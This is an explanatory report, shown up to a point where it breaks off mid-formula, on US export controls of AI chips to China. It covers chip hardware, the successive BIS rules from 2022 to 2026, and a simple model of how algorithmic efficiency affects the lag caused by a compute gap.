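# Chip export controls, population size and the AI competition between the United States and China

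## Chips, computing power and national output

The United States restricts exports to China of advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and of the machines and parts used to make them, in order to slow Chinese AI development. The most capable AI systems need very large amounts of computing power (compute), which comes from chips that China cannot yet make in large numbers.

The questions here are whether the controls slow China's AI development, whether Chinese developers can make up for missing chips by using older or weaker hardware more efficiently, and whether a population four times as large as the American one still matters if AI does much of the work. The third question also depends on chips, because AI that does people's work has to run on them, so a chip shortage could in time have the same effect as a shortage of workers.

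### What an AI chip is

An AI chip is a processor specialised for multiplying and adding many numbers at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for computer graphics, are the best-known kind. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware.

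The finished device is a package of several parts, which Epoch AI describes in a comparison of Huawei and Nvidia. One or more logic dies, flat pieces of silicon, do the arithmetic. Their speed depends largely on how many transistors (tiny on-off switches) the manufacturer can print on each square millimetre. A die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers now place several side by side. Stacks of memory dies next to them, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), hold the data and feed it to the logic dies through thousands of very short wires. Without fast memory, the arithmetic units would be idle much of the time. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

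Developers use tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. The chips have to keep exchanging partial results, so the links between them also affect how much useful work gets done. Nvidia sells a rack in which 72 GPUs share one fast connection. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 weaker chips across 16 racks, and Epoch AI judges that linking chips is arguably where Huawei competes best.

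Newer chips are more expensive but perform more computation per dollar and per unit of energy. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016 but performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar, and Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles about every 2.7 years. A country limited to older chips can still assemble a given amount of compute if it can get enough of them, but it must spend more money, use more electricity and link more chips together.

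### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips and send the designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which produces nearly all of the world's supply, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and logic in a step called advanced packaging. All of these manufacturers depend on specialised equipment. The most complex is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which etches features smaller than a virus onto silicon and is made only by ASML in the Netherlands.

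Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these stages. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* focuses on three of them: the most advanced logic wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into dies), packaging capacity, and HBM.

A stage becomes a chokepoint when every buyer depends on it and very few firms can perform it. The firms above are all in the United States or in places friendly to it, so a handful of governments acting together can cut a buyer off, and a buyer that wants to do without them has to replace several stages at once. *AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that predates the broad controls on AI chips, justifies targeting hardware on the grounds that general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms are poor targets for controls. A chip has to leave a factory and cross a border, which makes it easier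 to control than a file that anyone can copy. Remote access, the renting of chips in another country over a network, weakens that reasoning somewhat because no chip crosses the border.

China has its own companies at most stages of chip production. Huawei designs the Ascend series, the leading Chinese AI chips. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, makes the logic chips, and CXMT, its largest memory maker, is expanding production of high-bandwidth memory. China is furthest behind in chipmaking equipment. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to produce the most advanced lithography machines before 2030. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer patterns, which makes production slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the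 TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

Huawei's chips have also contained many foreign parts. A teardown of its main 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in. As those stocks run down, HBM supply has become the main limit on Huawei's output, which is a small fraction of Nvidia's.

### Training and inference

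A model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which are set during training. The developer passes text or other data through the model, measures how far its predictions miss, calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, measures the size of the training run. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues report in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the FLOP used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The largest system in their data, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips in March 2025, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed about 300 megawatts of power. Larger sites have opened since.

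Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, about 33% from longer training runs and about 27% from better chips. A developer with slow chips could in principle use more of them and train for longer, but export controls limit the number of chips as well as their quality.

Inference, which means running a trained model for users, has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the user's entire input at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token it has to reread the model's parameters and the record of the conversation so far from memory. Memory speed therefore tends to limit how fast decode runs.

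Huawei's Ascend 950, for example, comes in two versions with the same logic but different memory. The 950DT can move 4 terabytes of data a second and the 950PR 1.6. If a model has 100 gigabytes of parameters to read for each token, the 950DT can read them 40 times a second and the 950PR 16 times. Those are roughly the most tokens per second that each could give a single user, however fast its arithmetic. Operators raise the total by serving many users at once and sharing each reading among them. Nvidia's advantage is therefore greatest in training, while Huawei is more competitive in inference limited by memory bandwidth, as Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* points out.

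Training also favors concentrating chips, because those used in a run have to communicate closely, usually on one site and under one developer. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) paper by Barath Harithas, therefore argues that a country far behind in total compute could still gather enough chips in one laboratory to match the leaders, and that national totals are the wrong figure to watch. Harithas expects this approach to stop working once a single model needs millions of chips.

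The argument is weaker for inference. Copies of a finished model can run in many places, and a country's total stock of chips limits how many requests it can serve or how many AI workers it can employ. An AI worker is an amount of running AI that does the work of one human employee. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Developers also need chips for research, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts separately from training and inference.

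### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them tells little. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the unit as follows:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

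Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. "8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and 8 bits is now common in both training and inference.

This division sometimes requires a guess. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports finding no published 8-bit rating for Huawei's 910C, so it assumes twice the 16-bit rating, which makes each chip worth a little over three quarters of an H100. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

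The H100-equivalent measures only a chip's rated arithmetic speed, and its most important omission is probably memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. At those rates, speed grows nearly 130-fold in a decade and memory about eightfold. Comparing new chips with old ones in H100-equivalents therefore overstates the difference for any task limited by memory. The unit also misses some improvements altogether. Nvidia's H200, which IFP (the Institute for Progress, a think tank) describes as essentially a memory-heavy H100, counts as one H100-equivalent despite being better at inference.

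How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's on value for money can depend on the measure. Per dollar, Nvidia's B300 delivers about 3.4 times the arithmetic of Huawei's Ascend 950DT but the same memory bandwidth. Both comparisons rest on Epoch AI's assumption that the Huawei chip sells for around $20,000, as there is no authoritative price.

The unit also leaves out software and networking. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, which is far more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, so Nvidia's chips turn a larger share of their rated speed into useful work. Rated speed therefore probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform relative to Nvidia's. The links between chips could favour either side, depending on the task and how well the operator has built the cluster.

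In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. By this measure, capacity for agentic inference, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI still regards operations per second as the most useful single number. That number is a better guide to training than to how many users a stock of chips can serve.

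### Population and output

The question about population starts from an identity, which is true by definition:

GDP = population × output per person

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year. To measure what China can afford to buy abroad, including chips, market exchange rates are the right way to convert its GDP into dollars. Purchasing power parity (PPP) adjusts for lower prices inside China, so it better measures what the country can build and staff at home. PPP figures are in international dollars, each of which buys what a US dollar buys in the United States.

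The figures below are the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 projections for 2026, taken from Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026) and *China GDP per capita* (2026). The populations and the Chinese totals are calculated from these projections.

| 2026 | United States | China | China ÷ United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 343 million | 1.40 billion | 4.1 |
| Output per person, market rates | $92,883 | $14,730 | 0.16 |
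| GDP, market rates | $31.8 trillion | $20.6 trillion | 0.65 |
| Output per person, PPP | 92,883 | 31,023 | 0.33 |
| GDP, PPP | 31.8 trillion | 43.5 trillion | 1.37 |

China has about four times as many people as the United States. At market exchange rates, each person produces about a sixth as much as an American, so China's economy is roughly two thirds the size of the American one. At PPP, each person produces a third as much, and China's economy is more than a third larger. Statistics Times' *Projected GDP Ranking* (2025) projects that the American lead at market rates will be $11.2 trillion in both 2025 and 2026, while China's lead at PPP will grow from $10.4 trillion to $11.7 trillion.

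AI mainly affects output per person. If AI does a growing share of the work, output per person will depend increasingly on compute, as well as on skills, machinery and other things that make workers productive, and a country with many people and few chips will have little compute per person. The United States has 72% of recent AI compute and China has 10%, so the United States has about seven times as much in total and about thirty times as much per person. Whether that would outweigh China's fourfold advantage in population depends on how well AI can do the work of people.

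### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on the three questions is of very different kinds. Legal documents show what the rules forbid and what their drafters wanted, and theory shows what follows from a given set of assumptions. Chip counts measure the gap in hardware. A case study of a Chinese model can prove that something is possible with limited chips, but not that it is easy to repeat. Comparisons over time can track the gap between the two countries but seldom isolate its cause. Economic and demographic data give current values for the terms of the identity, and scenarios project them into future years. Many of the people supplying this evidence have a stake in the answer, including those at the AI developer Anthropic, at Nvidia and Huawei, and in both governments.

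## What the export rules restrict and what they are meant to do

US export controls mostly work by requiring a licence. A company that wants to send a listed item to a restricted buyer must apply for one from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces the rules. BIS publishes how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it expects to refuse, so the requirement is close to a ban. Under "case-by-case review", it may decide either way.

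Most AI chips do not pass through the United States, since TSMC makes them in Taiwan. BIS controls them through its foreign direct product rules, which cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. Every leading chip factory uses some American tools, so the controls apply to practically all advanced AI chips.

### October 2022: chips and the tools to make them

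The restrictions first became public on 1 September 2022, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* recounts, when it emerged that the government had stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. The general rule followed on 7 October. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

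- bit length × trillions of operations per second ≥ 4,800
- speed of its links to other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes a second

Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. In BIS's example, a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 600 trillion 8-bit ones, scores 4,800 either way. The later rules call this score total processing performance (TPP). An H100 scores about 15,800, so dividing a chip's TPP by that number converts it into H100-equivalents. Nvidia's older A100, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes a second, only just met both conditions.

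CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says the drafters of the rules assumed that AI capability came from the power of each chip and the number of chips a developer could network together. The rules tested chips for both qualities, which let American companies keep selling less advanced chips to China, in line with the Biden administration's motto, "small yard, high fence".

The rest of the package was meant to stop China from making such chips itself. According to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, the rules required American suppliers to get a licence before shipping to factories in China that made logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. (The nanometre figures denote generations of chipmaking, and smaller is more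 advanced.) Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while those for foreign-owned factories were reviewed case by case. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to help such factories, even when the goods involved were not American.

The equipment controls took effect the day they were released. Companies complained about the haste, and BIS replied a year later that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile tools and parts.

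### October 2023: a new test for chips

Nvidia soon made new versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100 but had a link speed of only 400 gigabytes a second. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so the slower link let Nvidia sell them without one. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked it, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. BIS judged that the altered chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by The Republic of Agora (2025), a site that reposts policy papers.

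BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed from the test. In its place came performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Chips designed for data centres fell into two classes:

| Class | Thresholds |
|---|---|
| Licence required, with presumption of denial for China | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
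| Notification zone | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and density from 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to 5.92 |

Without the density test, a designer could have divided a powerful chip into several small ones, each below the 4,800 threshold, and let the buyer connect them. For chips in the notification zone, exporters had to tell BIS before selling to China. Rhodium Group's *All In* points out that companies designing chips for that zone had to consider that BIS might move the thresholds again after seeing how the industry responded. The rule treated consumer chips, such as those for gaming, more leniently.

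BIS also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to other countries from which it feared chips would be passed on, though it presumed approval for most buyers there. Companies with headquarters in China needed a licence wherever they operated, so they could not avoid the requirement by taking delivery at a foreign subsidiary. The legal texts refer to Macau and "Country Group D:5", the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

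The rule took effect on 17 November 2023, although the government told Nvidia to apply the chip restrictions from 23 October.

### Memory, foundries and the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the next large package in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the list. The rule covers HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included all HBM then in production. This hurt Huawei, whose weak point was HBM. The control did not cover memory already mounted on a finished processor, so Nvidia could keep selling China a chip with plenty of HBM as long as its arithmetic was slow enough. The package also added 140 companies to BIS's Entity List of restricted buyers, according to CSIS's *Understanding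 the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

Huawei had used shell companies to obtain a large number of dies from TSMC, according to IFP. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule for foundries, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A foundry must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless, for example, BIS has approved its designer or an approved packaging company vouches for it.

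The AI Diffusion Rule of the same month went much further, requiring a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises its aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. A legal summary on JD Supra lists 18 favoured destinations, including the United States, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Some buyers there had to promise not to pass chips on to other countries, including by renting out access to them. For most other countries, the rule set a ceiling of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with further allowances for approved companies. It also controlled the parameters of the most powerful closed models.

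Most of the rule was to apply from 15 May 2025. Chip companies and allied governments objected, and days before that date the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. This left some doubt about which older requirements were still in force. BIS resolved part of that doubt on 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance confirming that Chinese-headquartered companies abroad had needed licences all along (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

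### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 thresholds. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth, which makes it poor for training and good for inference. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025 by sending Nvidia a letter, without publishing a new threshold. The letter required a licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and commitments it could no longer use.

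The ban lasted about three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal, arguing that Chinese developers should become dependent on American technology. That aim differs from denying them chips, and it also serves Nvidia's commercial interests.

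President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip with nearly seven times the H20's TPP. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It moved applications to export chips to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not.

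The exporter must show that the sales will not make American customers wait longer for chips or take factory capacity away from them. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the amount shipped to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

The policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country first. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), by the law firm Covington & Burling, notes that a 25% tariff would presumably apply when they enter. Oddly, a Chinese company can seek case-by-case approval for H200s in Shanghai, but the presumption of denial still applies to its data centre in Malaysia.

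The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that the H200 policy helps China develop better frontier models by giving it high-end chips it would not otherwise have.

### Four chips against the thresholds

The H100, H800, H20 and H200 show how the successive tests work. The figures below are Nvidia's specifications for the data-centre versions. The densities are calculated from the 814-square-millimetre logic die that all four chips share.

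| | H100 | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Link speed (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 900 | 900 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 3,350 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| **Sale to China** | | | | |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Presumed denial | No licence needed | Not yet on sale | Not yet on sale |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | Presumed denial | Presumed denial | No licence needed | Presumed denial |
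| April to July 2025 | Presumed denial | Presumed denial | Blocked by letter | Presumed denial |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | Presumed denial | Presumed denial | Licences promised | Presumed denial |
| Since January 2026 | Case by case | Presumed denial | Licence needed | Case by case |

The H800's total processing performance (TPP) was more than three times the 2022 test's threshold, and the chip was allowed only because its links to other chips were slow enough. The 2023 test ignored link speed, which put the H800 in the same class as the H100.

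The H20 passed the 2023 test by small margins. Its TPP of 2,368 is below the 4,800 threshold and just below the 2,400 at which one part of the notification zone begins. The other part begins at 1,600 but covers only chips with a density of at least 3.2, and the H20's density is 2.9. Nvidia achieved this low density by disabling much of a full-sized H100 die.

The H100, H200 and H800 are all within the performance limits of January 2026. However, the policy covers only chips on sale in the United States, and Nvidia made the H800 for China. The policy also caps a chip's exports to China at half its American sales, so the cap for the H800 would be zero.

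### Beijing's restrictions on buying

China's government has also discouraged purchases. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the American reversal on the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, such as location tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features. Chinese officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October.

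The H200 met similar resistance. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had instructions to block it, and later that month that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large internet companies. In February Nvidia told investors that Washington had licensed small amounts for Chinese customers, but that it had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow the imports. So more than two months after Trump's announcement, China had received few or no H200s. Nvidia's statement does not cover deliveries later in 2026.

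Because of these curbs, low sales of a chip after mid-2025 are weak evidence about the American rules. A sale needed the consent of both governments, and Beijing had its own reason to refuse, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

### November 2026: chips that Chinese companies rent

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips it could not buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule keeps most of that position. It controls the shipment of chips to a data centre according to who will use them.

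BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre abroad if the sender knows that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. BIS will review applications case by case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12 million TPP in total:

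12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 H100s

About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, each with a TPP of about 36,000, would reach the threshold, far fewer than the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus. *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the data-centre company Introl, describes one Chinese firm renting 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, about seven times the threshold.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's computing across several sites, because linked data centres count as one. An operator that starts serving Chinese companies after the chips have arrived also needs a licence for that change of use. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media.

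Under the official text, the licence requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so a data centre in Japan or Norway needs a licence if it serves enough Chinese demand. Some press coverage described the scope too narrowly. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote of data centres in countries under arms embargoes.

Under a separate provision, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will move on to China. Sales to buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but suppliers must report the shipments. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and restores the 2023 licence requirements for other countries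 where diversion is a risk.

The foundry provisions tighten the January 2025 presumption by giving some chip designers fewer ways to show that a chip is not restricted, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. This gives BIS more control over Chinese companies that design advanced chips and have them made in third countries.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia immediately warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. Morrison Foerster also expects disputes over earlier rentals, because the firm considers BIS's assertions about their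 legality contestable.

The timing was partly due to a scandal. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a week earlier, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

### Bills before Congress

American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* names four bills that would tighten the controls. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House and is before the Senate, would treat some remote use of controlled chips as an export. It could cover remote use of chips inside the United States, which the November rule does not seem to cover because no chip leaves the country. The Chip Security Act would require ways to check where exported chips are, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review sales to China.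 The MATCH Act would press allies to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with those of the United States. If any of these bills becomes law, a future administration could not withdraw it as easily as the present one dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

### What officials say the controls are for

The oldest and most consistent aim is to deny China military uses of AI. In 2022 BIS cited nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare and faster military decisions, along with the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The controls also cover civilian companies throughout China. BIS says this is because "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between commercial research and defence, makes it hard to tell where a chip will end up. BIS also has a legal reason to put security first, since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises controls for national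 security and foreign policy. Official documents would therefore be unlikely to name commercial advantage as the main purpose, even if some officials had it in mind.

Slowing the training of frontier models began as a means to that end. The 2023 rule describes advanced models as tools for improving weapons, and the 2026 rule is openly meant to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. The early thresholds fit this aim well because they measured arithmetic speed and link speed, which matter most in training. Paul Scharre, director of studies at CNAS, interpreted the goal as cutting China off from leading chips "without unduly constraining American businesses" (CNAS, 2023).

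The idea that the controls should limit the use of AI across China's economy has much less official support. BIS left the H20 legal for more than a year although the chip was good at inference, and in 2026 it exempted recommender systems, which are among the largest commercial uses of AI. However, the 2026 rule refers to running advanced models as well as training them, and the licence requirement applies whether a Chinese customer trains models or runs them. Morrison Foerster read the whole series of rules as an effort to limit the development and deployment of frontier AI for both civilian and military purposes. Officials may therefore accept a limit on deployment as a foreseeable effect, even where they do not give it as the aim.

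Officials have also spoken of keeping a lead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States should abandon its old goal of staying a couple of generations ahead and seek "as large of a lead as possible". BIS has a more modest aim in the H200 rule. It wants to maintain American "technological superiority" and ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States, which would be compatible with quite a narrow lead. The 50% cap limits China's H200s to half the number shipped to American users, but it does not set a ratio between the two countries' total computing power because it applies to each product separately.

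## Theory: can efficient software make up for fewer chips?

The export rules limit how many chips Chinese developers can get and how fast those chips are. What a developer can build with them also depends on its methods. Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency measures how few operations a developer needs for a given result, relative to the methods of some base year. If this year's methods need a sixth of the operations that last year's needed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today achieves what would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with last year's methods. Algorithmic efficiency covers the design of the model and the procedure for adjusting its parameters, and usually also the selection and cleaning of the training data.

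A developer with a tenth of its rival's chips can match the rival if its methods are ten times as efficient. Methods that both use don't change the ratio between them, because they multiply each developer's effective computing power by the same number. Whether software can make up for fewer chips therefore depends less on how much a new method saves than on who has it and for how long.

### Access and performance

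Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, turned this reasoning into a simple model. Money buys operations at a rate H, which depends on the hardware, and operations produce performance at a rate A, which depends on the algorithms:

performance = A(H(dollars))

Both functions improve over time. Export controls affect H by making each operation more expensive for a Chinese developer, and they may also limit how many operations the developer can buy at any price.

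An improvement in either function has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. Pilz and colleagues describe an imaginary "Capability X" that the largest investors reach first. After further improvements, companies with moderate budgets can afford it, and eventually individuals can too, but by then the largest investors have something better.

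If a military task needs only a fixed level of capability, the controls can delay China's use of AI for it but cannot prevent it for good. Efficiency gains that everyone shares do not remove the leader's advantage, however, if the task is a contest that the better model wins. Pilz and colleagues give algorithmic trading as an example of such a contest, and some kinds of combat and cyberattack may be others.

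The basic model assumes that everyone gets each improvement at the same time and uses only AI models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is quite true. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. With less published, new methods now spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and staff who change employers, which favours the leader. But when a company publishes its model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2, people who could never have trained the model can use it. Theft of the parameters can have the same effect.

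### A formula for the lag

The model becomes more useful with numbers. Suppose the leader has G times as much compute as the laggard, both supplies grow g-fold a year, and both sides use the same methods, whose efficiency grows e-fold a year. (The letter e is only a growth factor here, not the mathematical constant.) Each side's effective compute then grows g × e-fold a year. The laggard reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown G-fold, which takes this many years:

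lag = ln G ÷ ln(g × e)

With G = 10, g = 4 and e = 6, the lag is 2.30 ÷ 3.18 = 0.72 years, or about 9 months. With G = 5, it is about 6 months. The value of g is close to the long-run growth in training compute, which the statistics publisher Our World in Data estimates at roughly 4.3-fold a year. The value of e comes from the estimates discussed below, and the values of G are round numbers chosen for the example.

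If the leader keeps its methods secret and the laggard gets each one d years late, the formula becomes:

lag = (ln G + d × ln e) ÷ ln(g × e)

| Illustrative case | g | e | Lag if G = 10 (months) | Lag if G = 5 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 4 | 6 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Efficiency grows more slowly | 4 | 3 | 11.1 | 7.8 |
| Efficiency does not grow | 4 | 1 | 19.9 | 13.9 |
| Efficiency grows extremely fast | 4 | 50 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
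| Compute does not grow | 1 | 6 | 15.4 | 10.8 |
| Methods arrive 6 months late | 4 | 6 | 12.1 | 9.5 |
| Methods arrive 12 months late | 4 | 6 | 15.5 | 12.8 |

These examples illustrate how the inputs interact and are not estimates of the actual lag between the two countries. They suggest that even a large gap in chips causes a fairly short delay while the field is moving fast. Under the starting assumptions, each doubling of the gap, such as from a policy that halved China's compute, adds only 2.6 months to the delay. Secrecy that slows the spread of methods by six months has about the same effect, adding 3.4 months.

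Controls have more effect in this model if they slow the growth of China's compute year after year. Suppose American compute grows fourfold annually and Chinese compute twofold, starting from a tenfold gap. China would then need 11 months to reach the present American level. A year later, the gap would be twentyfold and the lag more than 14 months, and the lag would keep growing by over 3 months a year.

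The right value of G is uncertain. The United States has about seven times as much of the compute sold since 2022 as China, which would give a lag of about 7 months. But a training run uses one developer's chips, and the gap between the two countries' largest developers could be wider or narrower than the national gap.

### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually estimate how much of a rise in capability comes from extra compute and attribute the rest to better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to the way economists estimate productivity growth, which has the same weakness. Any error in the compute data, or in the assumed effect of compute, distorts the estimate of algorithmic progress.

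Better algorithms have long contributed to progress in computing. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 survey of fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation, which found that algorithms had typically contributed half as much as hardware or about the same amount. Algorithms have improved much faster in AI. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months over twelve years, which corresponds to e = 2.8.

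The best recent estimate is probably the one by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and most become useless within a few years because the best models get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then fitted this relationship:

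capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

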